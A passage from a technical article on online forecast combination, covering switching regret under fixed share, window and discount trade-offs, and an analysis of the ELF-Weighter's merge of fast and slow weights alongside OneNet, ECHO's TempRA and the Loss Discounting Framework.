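$$\hat\ell_\tau\;\le\;\ell_{\tau,k}+\frac1\eta\ln\frac{v_{\tau,k}}{w_{\tau-1,k}}+\frac{\eta M^2}{8}.$$

Choose $k$ at each step to be the forecaster that the comparator uses there, and add up the inequalities. The logarithms nearly cancel from one step to the next, and what remains depends on whether the comparator switched. If it stayed with the same forecaster, the sharing step cut that forecaster's weight by a factor of at most $1-\alpha$, which costs $\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$. If it switched, the new forecaster's weight was at least $\alpha/K$, which costs at most $\ln\frac K\alpha$. The starting weight of $1/K$ costs $\ln K$. With $S$ switches in $T$ updates, the switching regret is at most

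$$\frac1\eta\left[\ln K+S\ln\frac K\alpha+(T-1-S)\ln\frac1{1-\alpha}\right]+\frac{\eta M^2T}{8}.$$

The floor keeps the second term finite. Under the slow rule $\alpha$ is zero, so that term is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee relative to a comparator that switches.

The best $\alpha$ is the fraction of opportunities at which the comparator switches, $S/(T-1)$. For one switch in 160 updates, that is 0.0063, the bracket is 7.45, and the bound with the best η is 24.4, or about 0.15 per update. This is three times the slow weight's bound against a single fixed forecaster. If the best forecaster changes 16 times in 160 updates, the bound rises to 71. An equal average of two forecasters can never be more than $M/2$ per update behind the better one, or 80 in total, so the theorem's guarantee is then little better than that of simple averaging. Tracking is useful when switches are rare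 enough for the combiner to learn something between them.

As with ordinary regret, the bound improves for losses like squared error because the last term disappears. Herbster and Warmuth's bound for this case grows like $S\ln K+S\ln(T/S)$. For losses of at most 1, they also found an algorithm whose extra loss depends on the total loss of the best segmentation rather than the length of the record.

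Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues derive a related guarantee for every stretch of the record up to a chosen length. With two forecasters, losses between 0 and 1, and settings tuned for stretches of 80 updates, fixed share's total loss over any such stretch is at most about 15.6 higher than the better forecaster's, including over the 80 updates after a reversal. They also analyse another way of keeping a floor, which leaves the weights alone unless one falls below $\alpha/K$ and then moves them to the nearest set of weights that are all at least $\alpha/K$. Its bound is almost the same, so the method of sharing matters less than having a floor.

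Exponential discounting has no such guarantee over long records. Berrisch and Ziel warn that it cannot be expected to preserve the usual long-run results because old losses fade too quickly, although discounts that fall off as a power of a loss's age can preserve them. Average regret shrinks towards zero only if evidence keeps accumulating, and with a discount factor of 5/6 the effective memory never exceeds six updates.

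### A short window also pulls the weights towards equality

The window's weight in the table never passed 0.57 because the window sums only six losses. An advantage of 0.1 per update adds up to 0.6 over six losses, which gives log-odds of 0.3, compared with 4 for the slow weight after 80 losses. A shorter sum produces more equal weights however recent its losses are, even if conditions never change.

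This complicates any comparison between fast and slow weights that use the same η, as they do in the ELF-Weighter. If the fast weights do better, it may be because they responded to a change sooner, or because weights near the equal average suited the data. In the second case, an equal average would have done just as well without using any losses.

Rescaling η separates the two effects. One approach is to choose η so that the fast weight is as decisive as the slow weight. Turning a summed difference of 0.6 into log-odds of 4 requires an η of 0.5 × 80/6, or about 6.7. The two weights match only at 80 updates, because the slow weight's sum keeps growing and the window's does not.

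The other approach gives the whole history the same pull towards equal weights as the six-loss window, without favouring recent losses. It multiplies the average loss difference over the whole history by six and applies η = 0.5 as usual. In the reversal example, its total extra loss would be 7.65, compared with 8.05 for the slow weight and 6.89 for the window. So about a third of the window's improvement over the slow weight came from the stronger pull towards equal weights, and the rest from favouring recent losses. The split would be different on other data, but this control takes almost no computation to run.

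Some weighting rules avoid the problem by using average losses. The formula in the World Bank's *Forecast Combination* makes each forecaster's weight proportional to $1/\text{MSE}^\kappa$, where the mean squared error covers a sliding window of earlier periods. If B's mean squared error is twice A's and κ is 1, A gets two thirds of the weight whether the window holds six periods or 600. The window length controls only how much history the weights use, and κ controls how strongly they favor forecasters with lower errors. Setting κ to 0 gives equal weights.

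### Speed against noise

Suppose the loss difference between A and B, so far exactly 0.1 at every update, now varies independently and normally with a standard deviation of 0.2, and A is better by 0.1 on average. The table shows how often a window of each length would favour B by mistake, and how many updates it would take after a reversal for the expected total difference in the window to return to zero.

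| Window length | Updates to equality after a reversal | Chance of favouring the worse forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 19% |
| 6 | 3 | 11% |
| 12 | 6 | 4% |
| 24 | 12 | 0.7% |

The choice of η changes neither column, just as it does not affect the slow weight's return to equality. The noise here is mild; with the standard deviation of 1 used earlier, a six-loss window would favour the worse forecaster 40% of the time.

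Discounting offers a somewhat better trade-off than a window. With a factor of 5/6, it favours the wrong forecaster about 5% of the time, the same as a window of 11 losses, but it returns to equality after 3.8 updates, compared with 5.5 for the window. The total turns around quickly because the newest losses carry the most influence, while the long tail of older losses still averages out some of the noise. However, discounting still has 13% of its adjustment left after 11 updates, when the window has finished.

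How much the mistakes matter depends on η. If two forecasters are equally good, any movement in the weights is noise. With the standard deviation of each difference still at 0.2, the sum of six differences has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √6 = 0.49. With η = 0.5, the log-odds vary by 0.24. When the weights are nearly equal, a change in log-odds changes the weight by a quarter as much, so the weight varies by 0.06. The slow weight varies more because noise accumulates in its total. After 80 updates, the standard deviation is 0.89 for its log-odds and about 0.19 for the weight itself. The weight's standard deviation reaches 0.31 after 400 updates, but under fixed share with α = 0.01 it levels off at about 0.15.

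It may seem harmless to shift weight between two equally good forecasters, but it gives up some of the benefit of averaging. If their errors are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the combined forecast has an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2\left(w^2+(1-w)^2\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(1+4\left(w-\tfrac12\right)^2\right).$$

Equal weights are best, and fluctuations in the weight raise the expected squared error by four times their variance. The increase is 1.5% for the six-loss window and 15% for the slow weight after 80 updates. Independent errors are the most favourable case in ordinary practice, and forecasters who share most of their errors would lose much less.

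The short window looks safer by this measure, despite using so little data, again because it pulls the weights towards equality. If η is raised to 6.7, the value that made the window as decisive as the slow weight, the window becomes the riskier choice. Its log-odds then have a standard deviation of 3.3, and its weight varies by about 0.38, twice as much as the slow weight's. About half the time, one of the two equally good forecasters would hold more than 90% of the weight. The expected squared error would be 57% higher than with equal weights.

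A high η can still be worth using if the differences between forecasters are large. When A really is better by 0.1 and the noise is 0.2, the window gives A 86% of the weight on average with η = 6.7, compared with 57% with η = 0.5. But someone choosing η in advance doesn't know whether the next gap will be real, and with a window this short, an η high enough to make good use of large real gaps also shifts the weights in response to luck.

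### Choosing how much to forget

van Eijk and Ghosh (2025), in *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses*, call the amount of extra weight for recent observations "the main question". They combine financial analysts' forecasts of company revenue, and their discounts have the form $e^{-\lambda n}$ for a loss $n$ periods old, so λ = 0 treats all periods alike. The traditional answer is to try a grid of values for λ. They also develop a Bayesian version, which treats λ as one more unknown and estimates it together with the rest of the model.

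Berrisch and Ziel's method runs the combiner with many forgetting rates at once, from almost zero to one half, and at each step uses the weights from the rate with the lowest total loss so far. They tested it on simulated data in which the best weights for two forecasters drifted over time. The loss was the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the error of a forecast for a whole probability distribution. Over 1,000 simulations, forgetting reduced the mean loss by 0.4%, from 0.2956 to 0.2943. In a version that also smoothed the weights across the distribution, it reduced the loss by 0.8%, from 0.2953 to 0.2930. These gains are small for data designed to make a full memory suboptimal, but the drift was gradual, and forgetting would probably have helped more if the best weights had reversed abruptly.

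They also warn that combiners that tune their own learning rate, such as BOA, must apply forgetting to every running total, including those that determine η. Otherwise the learning rate keeps falling as if the old losses still counted, and the combiner responds less and less to recent ones.

In *Generalized Gibbs Ensemble Weighting for Forecast Combination*, Nuthanakaluva and Gaddam (August 2026) weight forecasters by an iterative variant of exponential weighting and keep every weight above a floor of about 0.0001. They use exponential smoothing to choose among candidate settings, which include learning rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Whenever the combiner tries a setting, its smoothed loss becomes 0.9 times the old value plus 0.1 times the new loss, for an effective memory of ten trials. The combiner then moves to the setting with the lowest smoothed loss, after subtracting a bonus for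 settings that it has rarely tried. Recent results therefore determine how strongly the weights respond to the forecasters' losses, but those losses are not discounted with age.

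## The merge step: blending fast and slow weights

A slow weight works well while conditions are stable, and a fast weight adjusts sooner when they change. A combiner can compute both and set the influence of each based on their past losses. Lee and colleagues do this in the ELF-Weighter, which they presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The first preprint uses the name AdapTS-Weighter for the same method.

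### What the ELF-Weighter combines

Forecaster A is a foundation model with frozen parameters. Forecaster B is a small linear model that forecasts a series from its last 520 values. Every 200 time steps, the system refits B to all the data seen so far, using least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. B works on the series after a Fourier transform, which rewrites it as a sum of waves, and drops the 10% of waves with the highest frequencies to save computation.

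The two forecasters capture different patterns. On one road-traffic series, Lee and colleagues found that the foundation model TTM reproduced the daily cycle but missed the weekend drop in traffic, which the linear model had learned from that series. The linear model needs data to learn such patterns, so the combined forecast leaves it out for the first five update steps, which span 1,000 time steps, or about six weeks of hourly data.

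Each series has its own weights, so a traffic dataset with 862 series has 862 sets of weights. On seven series of hourly transformer readings, the weight of the foundation model Chronos fell over time in most series as the linear model learned, but in some it stayed above one half throughout. A single weight shared by all seven series would have been wrong for some of them.

The gradual learning also creates a problem for the slow weight. B's losses from the months when it had little data stay in the total permanently and count against B long after it has improved.

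### Three exponential weights

At each update step $\tau$, the ELF-Weighter computes four losses, each a mean MASE over the latest 200 time steps. $\ell_{\tau,\text{A}}$ and $\ell_{\tau,\text{B}}$ are the losses of the two forecasters. $\ell_{\tau,\text{fast}}$ and $\ell_{\tau,\text{slow}}$ are the losses the combined forecast would have had with the fast weight alone and with the slow weight alone.

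The slow weight of A is the same as before, $w^{\text{slow}}_\tau=1/(1+e^{\eta(L_{\tau,\text{A}}-L_{\tau,\text{B}})})$, with all losses since the start in the totals. The fast weight of A starts afresh at every update from a window of recent losses, where the italic $B$ is again the window length:

$$w^{\text{fast}}_\tau=\frac{e^{-\eta\sum_{i=\tau-B}^{\tau}\ell_{i,\text{A}}}}{e^{-\eta\sum_{i=\tau-B}^{\tau}\ell_{i,\text{A}}}+e^{-\eta\sum_{i=\tau-B}^{\tau}\ell_{i,\text{B}}}}$$

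The merge weight β is the share that goes to the fast weight. It is a third exponential weight, and its two "forecasters" are the fast-weighted and slow-weighted forecasts:

$$\beta_\tau=\frac{\beta_{\tau-1}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{\tau,\text{fast}}}}{\beta_{\tau-1}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{\tau,\text{fast}}}+(1-\beta_{\tau-1})\,e^{-\eta\ell_{\tau,\text{slow}}}}$$

The final weight of A is a blend of the two:

$$w_\tau=\beta_\tau\,w^{\text{fast}}_\tau+(1-\beta_\tau)\,w^{\text{slow}}_\tau$$

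The combiner uses $w_\tau$ for the next 200 time steps. Lee and colleagues set $B=5$ and used η = 0.5 in all three rules. They chose these values in advance and kept them for every dataset, because someone deploying a forecaster cannot tune settings on future data.

With $B=5$, the fast weight's sum has six terms, although the preprint's text implies five. The pseudocode in its appendix has the same six-term sum. The extra loss has little effect. If A is better by 0.1 per update, the fast weight is 0.57 with six losses and 0.56 with five.

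Only the pseudocode shows that the losses of the fast-weighted and slow-weighted forecasts at step $\tau$ use the weights from step $\tau-1$. This keeps the comparison fair, because fast weights that already included the latest losses would give more weight to whichever forecaster had just done well, making the fast-weighted forecast look better than it could have been in practice.

Lee and colleagues took their inspiration from complementary learning systems, a neuroscience theory in which one part of the brain, the hippocampus, learns quickly from recent experience while another, the neocortex, slowly builds up general knowledge. *Learning Fast and Slow* (2022), which used the same theory to design a neural network for online forecasting, stresses that the two interact, with the hippocampus helping to consolidate experiences into a more general representation. In the ELF-Weighter, by contrast,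 the fast and slow weights are separate summaries of the same losses, and neither affects the other.

### Blending the weights blends the forecasts

Let $f_\text{A}$ and $f_\text{B}$ be the two forecasts. Blending the fast-weighted and slow-weighted forecasts with shares β and 1 − β gives

$$\beta\left[w^{\text{fast}}f_\text{A}+(1-w^{\text{fast}})f_\text{B}\right]+(1-\beta)\left[w^{\text{slow}}f_\text{A}+(1-w^{\text{slow}})f_\text{B}\right].$$

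Collecting the terms in $f_\text{A}$ gives the coefficient $\beta w^{\text{fast}}+(1-\beta)w^{\text{slow}}$, which is the final weight. So the combiner can blend either the weights or the forecasts and get the same result.

For example, suppose A forecasts 20 degrees and B forecasts 24, the fast weight on A is 0.6, the slow weight on A is 0.9, and β = 0.25. The fast-weighted forecast is 21.6 and the slow-weighted one is 20.4, and blending them gives 20.7. Blending the weights first gives A a weight of 0.825, which produces the same forecast. If the temperature turns out to be 22, the absolute errors are 0.4 for the fast-weighted forecast and 1.6 for the slow-weighted one. With absolute error as the loss and η = 0.5, the log-odds of β rise by 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and β goes from 0.25 to 0.38.

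Since β is between 0 and 1, the final weight is always between the fast and slow weights. If both favour the wrong forecaster, the final weight will too, whatever the value of β.

### A bound against the better of the two

In the preprint, Lee and colleagues state the regret bound for exponential weighting in general but do not apply it to the merge step. The bound is easy to apply there because the merge step is exponential weighting with two forecasters and MASE is convex in the forecast.

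Write $\delta_\tau=\ell_{\tau,\text{fast}}-\ell_{\tau,\text{slow}}$ for the difference between the two losses at step $\tau$. By convexity, the loss of the merged forecast is at most $\beta_{\tau-1}\ell_{\tau,\text{fast}}+(1-\beta_{\tau-1})\ell_{\tau,\text{slow}}$. Hoeffding's lemma applies to an interval of width $|\delta_\tau|$, since only two losses are involved, and gives

$$\hat\ell_\tau\;\le\;-\frac1\eta\ln\!\left(\beta_{\tau-1}e^{-\eta\ell_{\tau,\text{fast}}}+(1-\beta_{\tau-1})e^{-\eta\ell_{\tau,\text{slow}}}\right)+\frac{\eta\,\delta_\tau^2}{8}.$$

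Adding this up over all steps makes the logarithms collapse, as they did for the slow weight. If β starts at one half, the result is

$$\hat L_T\;\le\;\min\left(L_T^{\text{fast}},\,L_T^{\text{slow}}\right)+\frac{\ln 2}{\eta}+\frac\eta8\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\delta_\tau^2 .$$

With η = 0.5, the second term is 1.39 however long the record is. The last term is small when the fast and slow weights give similar losses. If their MASEs differ by 0.1 at each of 84 updates, it adds only 0.05, and the merged forecast's average MASE is at most 0.017 above that of the better weight, or about 1% of a MASE of 1.5. This bound is far more informative than the one for the slow weight, which was 0.58 per update with the same η and losses of up to 3.

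The merge step also limits the harm from a bad fast weight, because the merged forecast can't do much worse than the slow weight. The fast weight has no regret bound against the best single forecaster, but the slow weight does, so the merged forecast's regret is at most the slow weight's regret plus the two extra terms. The proof assumes that each loss is known before the next update, which may not be true when the forecast horizon is long.

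However, the bound compares the merged forecast with one weighting rule used from beginning to end. A combiner that used the slow weight in calm periods and the fast weight after a change could do much better than either rule alone, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the merged forecast will match it.

### The reversal with a merged weight

The reversal example from the earlier sections shows what the bound leaves out. Forecaster A's loss is 0.1 lower than B's on each of the first 80 updates, and after that B's is 0.1 lower than A's. All three rules use η = 0.5, the fast window holds six losses, and β starts at 0.5. As before, we treat the loss of a combination as the weighted mean of the two forecasters' losses.

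| Updates since the reversal | Slow weight of A | Fast weight of A | Merge weight β | Final weight of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 70 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 120 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

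The final weight takes 70 updates to reach one half, compared with 80 for the slow weight and 3 for the fast weight. With an update every 200 hours, 70 updates take about 19 months.

During the first 80 updates the slow weight is better because it puts more weight on A. By the reversal, its total loss is 2.06 lower than the fast weight's, and β has dropped to 0.26. After the reversal, the fast weight has to make up that difference before β can pass one half, which takes 41 updates. The final weight on A takes another 29 to fall below one half, because the fast weight gives A 43%, just under half, while the slow weight still gives A far more. β then lags in the opposite direction, because the slow weight is better again from update 87, but at update 120 β still gives most of the influence to the fast weight.

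Over the 160 updates, the merged forecast's total loss is 7.40 higher than that of a combiner that switched from A to B at the right moment. The slow weight's total is 8.05 higher than that combiner's, and the fast weight's is 6.89 higher. The merged forecast's loss is therefore 0.51 higher than that of the better of its two inputs, well within the bound of 1.40. Using the slow weight for the first 80 updates and the fast weight for the next 80 would have given a total 4.83 higher than the switching combiner's.

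A larger gap between the forecasters changes the timing a great deal:

| Loss gap between A and B | β at the reversal | Updates until β passes ½ | Updates until A's final weight falls below ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 41 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 36 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 19 | 21 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 7 | 8 |

The slow weight takes 80 updates and the fast weight takes 3 in every row. With a gap of 1.0, the fast weight gives A 95% before the reversal, so its loss is only about 0.05 higher per update than that of a slow weight near 100%. Once the window has filled with new losses, the fast weight gives A only 5%, and its loss is 0.95 lower per update than the slow weight's. A few updates then erase a disadvantage that built up over 80. With a gap of 0.1, the fast weight's loss is up to 0.04 higher per update before the reversal and at most 0.055 lower after it, so recovery is slow.

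The merge weight, like the slow weight, depends on every past loss, so it reacts quickly only when the gap is large. It also reacts more slowly after a longer calm period. If A had been ahead for 800 updates instead of 80, the final weight would take 636 updates to fall below one half with a gap of 0.1, and 43 with a gap of 1.0.

The row for 0.1 is closer to the averages in Lee and colleagues' tests, where the average MASEs of the foundation model TTM and the linear forecaster differed by at most 0.09 on every dataset and horizon. The gap on a single series over a few weeks can be much larger.

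Using the weighted mean for the loss of a combination also ignores the benefit of averaging. That benefit favours the fast weight because it is usually closer to one half. If two forecasters are equally good and their errors are independent, β would tend to rise even when conditions have not changed, so a high β is weak evidence of a distribution shift.

### Letting the merge weight forget

Making β depend only on recent losses too barely reduces the total extra loss in the reversal with a gap of 0.1. If β uses the last six differences between the fast and slow losses, still with η = 0.5, the total extra loss falls from 7.40 to about 7.3, but the final weight of A takes 74 updates to fall below one half, four more than before. The six differences are so small that β stays between 0.47 and 0.54, so the result is nearly the same as a fixed half-and-half blend of the fast and slow weights.

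The trouble is the learning rate. The fast-weighted and slow-weighted forecasts are two mixtures of the same pair of forecasts, so their losses differ much less than the forecasters' own losses do. Under the weighted-mean assumption,

$$\delta_\tau=\left(w^{\text{fast}}_{\tau-1}-w^{\text{slow}}_{\tau-1}\right)\left(\ell_{\tau,\text{A}}-\ell_{\tau,\text{B}}\right).$$

The first factor never exceeds 0.56 in the example and is far smaller much of the time, so a learning rate that suits the forecasters is too low for the merge step. The squared differences $\delta_\tau^2$ sum to about 0.21 over the 160 updates, and the bound is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln 2/0.21}$, or about 5. That is ten times the value the ELF-Weighter uses for all three weights.

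The same thing could happen on real data. Lee and colleagues tracked Chronos's weights on hourly transformer readings, where the versions with only the fast weight and only the slow weight had average MASEs within 0.002 of each other. A constant difference of 0.002 would move β only from 0.50 to 0.52 over 84 updates. The difference could be larger on individual series, but on a typical one β would probably stay close to its starting value.

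Raising the merge step's η to 5 while keeping its full memory shortens the wait in the example from 70 updates to 48 and reduces the total extra loss to about 7.05. With both η = 5 and the six-difference window, A's final weight drops from 0.89 to 0.53 within six updates of the reversal, and the total extra loss falls to about 6.2, lower than for the fast or slow weight alone. The weight then stays just above one half for a long time, because even a β of 1 could only lower it to the fast weight's 0.43.

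The first drawback of forgetting is that β no longer settles. While A stays ahead by 0.1, the slow weight approaches 1 and a β with full memory approaches 0, so the total loss added by the merge step never exceeds the bound. With a six-difference window and η = 5, β stays near 0.22 indefinitely, and the merge step loses about 0.009 per update relative to the slow weight. After about 150 updates, this adds up to 1.4, the most the merge step with full memory could have lost over the entire record.

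Noise makes this worse. The formula for $\delta_\tau$ shows that a forgetful merge weight depends on the same recent differences as the fast weight, so it isn't an independent check. When B looks better for a while by chance, the fast weight moves towards B and β moves towards the fast weight.

Pfeffer (2025) notes in *Context-Aware Inference via Performance Forecasting in Decentralized Learning Networks* that any weights based on past performance have to average over a reasonable number of rounds, so they react to a change only after it has happened, and usually slowly. Adding another layer of weights does not remove the need to average, because the new layer also has to learn from past losses.

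Fixed share is a less drastic way to forget. Applied to β, it keeps both the fast and the slow weights from losing all influence, and the switching-regret bound then applies to the choice between them. In the reversal example, with η = 5 and α = 0.0063, the bound guarantees a total extra loss of at most 6.45. Of this, 4.83 comes from switching between the slow and fast weights at the right moment, and 1.62 from having to learn when to switch. With η = 0.5, learning when to switch would add about 14.9 to the bound, making the guarantee useless.

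The right learning rate for β depends on how noisy the losses are, which is unknown at the start. The example so far has no noise, which is why an η of 5 suits it. If the loss differences between A and B had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the fast and slow weights stayed roughly as they are in the table, the same formula would give an η of about 2.3. With a standard deviation of 1, it would give about 0.5, the value Lee and colleagues chose.

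## Other ways to combine several memory lengths

Other combiners also use several memory lengths, but they set the blend differently from the ELF-Weighter. OneNet trains a small network to correct the slow weight, while TempRA fixes the blend in advance. The Loss Discounting Framework discounts old evidence about which memory length works best. Some online learning algorithms keep starting new copies of the combiner instead of using a chosen set of memory lengths.

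### A learned correction to the slow weight

*OneNet* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) combines two neural networks that forecast many series at once and keep training as data arrive. One network forecasts each series from its own past, and the other also uses relations between the series. Each series has its own pair of combination weights.

The long-term weights $w_i$ come from exponential weighting with squared error. The paper calls this exponentiated gradient descent, but its formula uses each forecaster's own loss, so it is the plain rule and not the gradient version. A much smaller network then produces a short-term correction $b_i$ for each forecaster. Its inputs are the two forecasts from the previous step, each multiplied by its long-term weight, and the outcome. The final weight is

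$$\tilde w_i=\frac{w_i+b_i}{\sum_j (w_j+b_j)} .$$

Suppose the long-term weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the corrections are −0.2 and +0.4. The sums are 0.7 and 0.5, and dividing A's sum by the total of 1.2 gives A a final weight of about 0.58. After each outcome, the system adjusts the small network to reduce the squared error of the combined forecast.

An exponential merge weight keeps the final weight between the fast and slow weights, whereas a correction can move it in either direction. The correction also depends on the forecasts themselves, not just the size of past losses. However, the paper's regret bound for exponential weighting covers only the long-term weights, so there is no guarantee that the correction helps.

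Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately on four datasets at horizons of 1, 24 and 48 steps. The errors on one dataset, the electricity consumption of 321 clients, are about ten times as large as on the other three and dominate the overall average. The table therefore also gives the mean squared errors for that dataset separately from the rest.

| Weights | All 12 tests | Electricity consumption (3 tests) | Other datasets (9 tests) |
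|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.918 | 2.87 | 0.268 |
| Long-term weights only | 0.797 | 2.34 | 0.282 |
| Small network only | 0.778 | 2.25 | 0.286 |
| Both (OneNet) | 0.747 | 2.21 | 0.260 |

On electricity consumption, OneNet's error was 23% lower than the equal average's, and the long-term weights alone achieved most of that. On the other datasets, the equal average beat both parts on their own, and OneNet beat the equal average by only 3%, which could easily be chance. On one of the nine tests on these datasets, OneNet's error had a standard deviation of 0.10 between training runs, more than its total advantage of 0.07 over all nine. The tests at the two longer horizons also gave the combiner outcomes before they would have been available in practice.

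It is also unclear how much of the gain came from a shorter memory. The small network learns from the error of the combined forecast, so it can exploit errors that cancel each other. The gradient version also does this, without a network, but OneNet was not compared with it. At a horizon of 48, changing the learning rate of the long-term weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 altered the error by about 2% at most, while the same change to the small network's learning rate altered it by 6% to 40%. The network seems to have had more influence than the long-term weights, and it was harder to tune.

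### Three views with a fixed blend

*ECHO* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) corrects each forecast from a foundation model in two ways. Correction A moves the forecast towards what followed similar stretches of the series in the past. Correction B adds an estimate of the foundation model's error, learned from its earlier errors. ECHO then combines the two corrected forecasts using TempRA (Temporal Reliability Aggregation), which sets their weights based on their past performance, assessed in three ways called views.

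The long view applies exponential weighting to past forecasts whose whole horizon has been observed, using only forecasts that start at least one horizon apart. Forecasts that start closer together overlap. If a system forecasts 64 hours ahead every hour, one unusual hour falls within 64 consecutive forecasts, and exponential weighting on all of them would count it 64 times. The short view applies the same rule to the latest eight of the spaced forecasts, which cover 512 hours, or about three weeks.

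Both views use η = 1 and divide each squared error by the squared error of a forecast that repeats the last observed value. If A's scaled loss is 0.05 lower than B's on every forecast, the short view gives A 60% of the weight, while the long view gives it more than 99% after 92 forecasts. The short view therefore keeps the weights close to equal, as the ELF-Weighter's fast weight does.

The recent view works differently. It takes the latest 32 forecasts without any spacing and finds the weight that would have minimised their squared error. Let $m_{AA}$ and $m_{BB}$ be the mean squared errors of A and B, and let $m_{AB}$ be the mean product of their errors, called the cross-moment. With weight $w$ on A, the mean squared error of the combination is

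$$w^2m_{AA}+(1-w)^2m_{BB}+2w(1-w)m_{AB}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w^{\text{recent}}=\frac{m_{BB}-m_{AB}}{m_{AA}+m_{BB}-2m_{AB}},$$

and TempRA moves any result outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.

The cross-moment measures how much the errors cancel. In the earlier example, where A is always 1 too high and B always 2 too low, the three moments are 1, 4 and −2. The formula gives A a weight of (4 + 2)/(1 + 4 + 4) = ⅔, which makes the errors cancel exactly, whereas the plain exponential rule moves past that weight.

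Fitting weights to recent errors can also fit noise. In the OneNet tests, unrestricted least-squares weights had an average error of 1.003, worse than the 0.918 from equal weights. TempRA's version is more constrained because it estimates one number and keeps it between 0 and 1. It uses 32 × 64 = 2,048 errors, but with a forecast every hour these cover only 95 different hours.

The weight is least stable when the errors of A and B are similar, which is likely in ECHO because both corrections start from the same forecast. Suppose $m_{AA}=1$, $m_{BB}=1.1$ and $m_{AB}=0.98$. The weight on A is 0.86, but it drops to 0.50 if $m_{BB}$ falls to 1. This instability does little harm, because forecasts with such similar errors are nearly interchangeable. Keeping the weight at 0.86 after the change would raise the squared error by only 0.5%.

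The final weight is a blend of the three views:

$$w=\lambda_{\text{long}}w^{\text{long}}+\lambda_{\text{short}}w^{\text{short}}+\lambda_{\text{recent}}w^{\text{recent}}$$

The coefficients λ are non-negative and sum to one. Zhang, Dai and colleagues choose them on validation data, a stretch of the series before the test period, and then keep them fixed.

A fixed blend adds no lag of its own. If the long view has a coefficient of 0.4 and still puts all its weight on A, A's combined weight falls to 0.4 as soon as the other two views put all their weight on B. An exponential merge weight would first have to learn that the long view had become unreliable. But TempRA can't learn this at all, so a blend chosen in a calm validation period could work poorly later.

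On three datasets, no single view was consistently best, and using all three views together was best or close to it. TempRA beat fixed combination weights by less than 1% on average.

### Weighting the discount factors

Exponential discounting needs a discount factor, and the best value may change over time. *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection* (Bernaciak and Griffin, 2022) addresses this by extending dynamic model averaging, a method Raftery and colleagues introduced in 2010.

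Dynamic model averaging combines density forecasts, which give a whole probability distribution instead of a single number. Let $p_k(y_t)$ be the density that model $k$ gave to the outcome at time $t$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. Apart from a tiny constant, the update is

$$w_{t+1,k}=\frac{\left(w_{t,k}\,p_k(y_t)\right)^{\gamma}}{\sum_j\left(w_{t,j}\,p_j(y_t)\right)^{\gamma}} .$$

Taking logarithms and applying the update repeatedly gives

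$$\ln w_{t+1,k}=\sum_{n=1}^{t}\gamma^{n}\ln p_k(y_{t+1-n})+\text{constant}.$$

This is exponential weighting with $-\ln p_k$ as the loss and $\gamma$ as both the discount factor and the learning rate. With $\gamma = 1$ it becomes Bayesian model averaging, which never discounts old evidence.

The Loss Discounting Framework runs such a combiner with many discount factors at once, without the extra factor of $\gamma$ in the learning rate. This first layer produces one combined forecast for each discount factor. A second layer treats these combined forecasts as forecasters. If $q_\gamma(y_t)$ is the density that the combination with discount factor $\gamma$ gave to the outcome, its weight in the second layer is

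$$v_{t+1,\gamma}\;\propto\;\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{t}(\gamma')^{\,n-1}\ln q_\gamma(y_{t+1-n})\right).$$

The second discount factor, $\gamma'$, controls how quickly the combiner discounts old evidence about which memory length works best. Either layer can select the best candidate instead of averaging. Selecting in the second layer with $\gamma' = 1$ is close to Berrisch and Ziel's way of choosing a forgetting rate. The ELF-Weighter's merge step resembles a second layer that averages over two memory lengths with $\gamma' = 1$.

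The log score is the logarithm of the density a forecast gave to the outcome, so higher is better. With γ′ = 1 and 12 discount factors, the second layer's total log score over the whole record is at most ln 12, or about 2.5, below that of the best single discount factor. This guarantee, like the bound for the ELF merge, does not cover switching between memory lengths. Setting γ′ below 1 lets the combiner follow changes but loses the guarantee.

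Bernaciak and Griffin first tried this on simulated data. The true level jumped between −1, 0 and 1 at irregular times over about 2,000 steps, and each of 20 forecasters assumed a different fixed level. They then combined monthly forecasts of nine exchange rates against the US dollar, using pools of 32 and 2,048 models. The data ran from 1989 to 2020, with the first ten years reserved for calibration. The table gives mean log scores, with averaging in both layers of the framework. The best values of γ and γ′ were chosen in hindsight from the tabulated settings.

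| Method | Simulation | 32 exchange-rate models | 2,048 exchange-rate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | – | 21.71 | 20.82 |
| Best single model in hindsight | – | 21.77 | 21.78 |
| Bayesian model averaging | −4.34 | – | 21.91 |
| Dynamic model averaging, best γ | −0.49 | 22.11 | 22.22 |
| Loss Discounting Framework, γ′ = 1 | −0.49 | 22.04 | 22.17 |
| Loss Discounting Framework, best γ′ | −0.42 | 22.16 | 22.37 |

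With γ′ = 1, the second layer was no better than a single well-chosen discount factor, and slightly worse on exchange rates. It did better only when it also discounted its own evidence. This supports the idea that a merge weight with full memory loses much of the benefit of several memory lengths.

For the larger pool, the gain over dynamic model averaging was 0.15, so the combined forecast gave the outcome 16% more density in a typical month. The density covers nine exchange rates jointly, so this is only about 1.7% per rate. For the smaller pool, the gain was a third as large.

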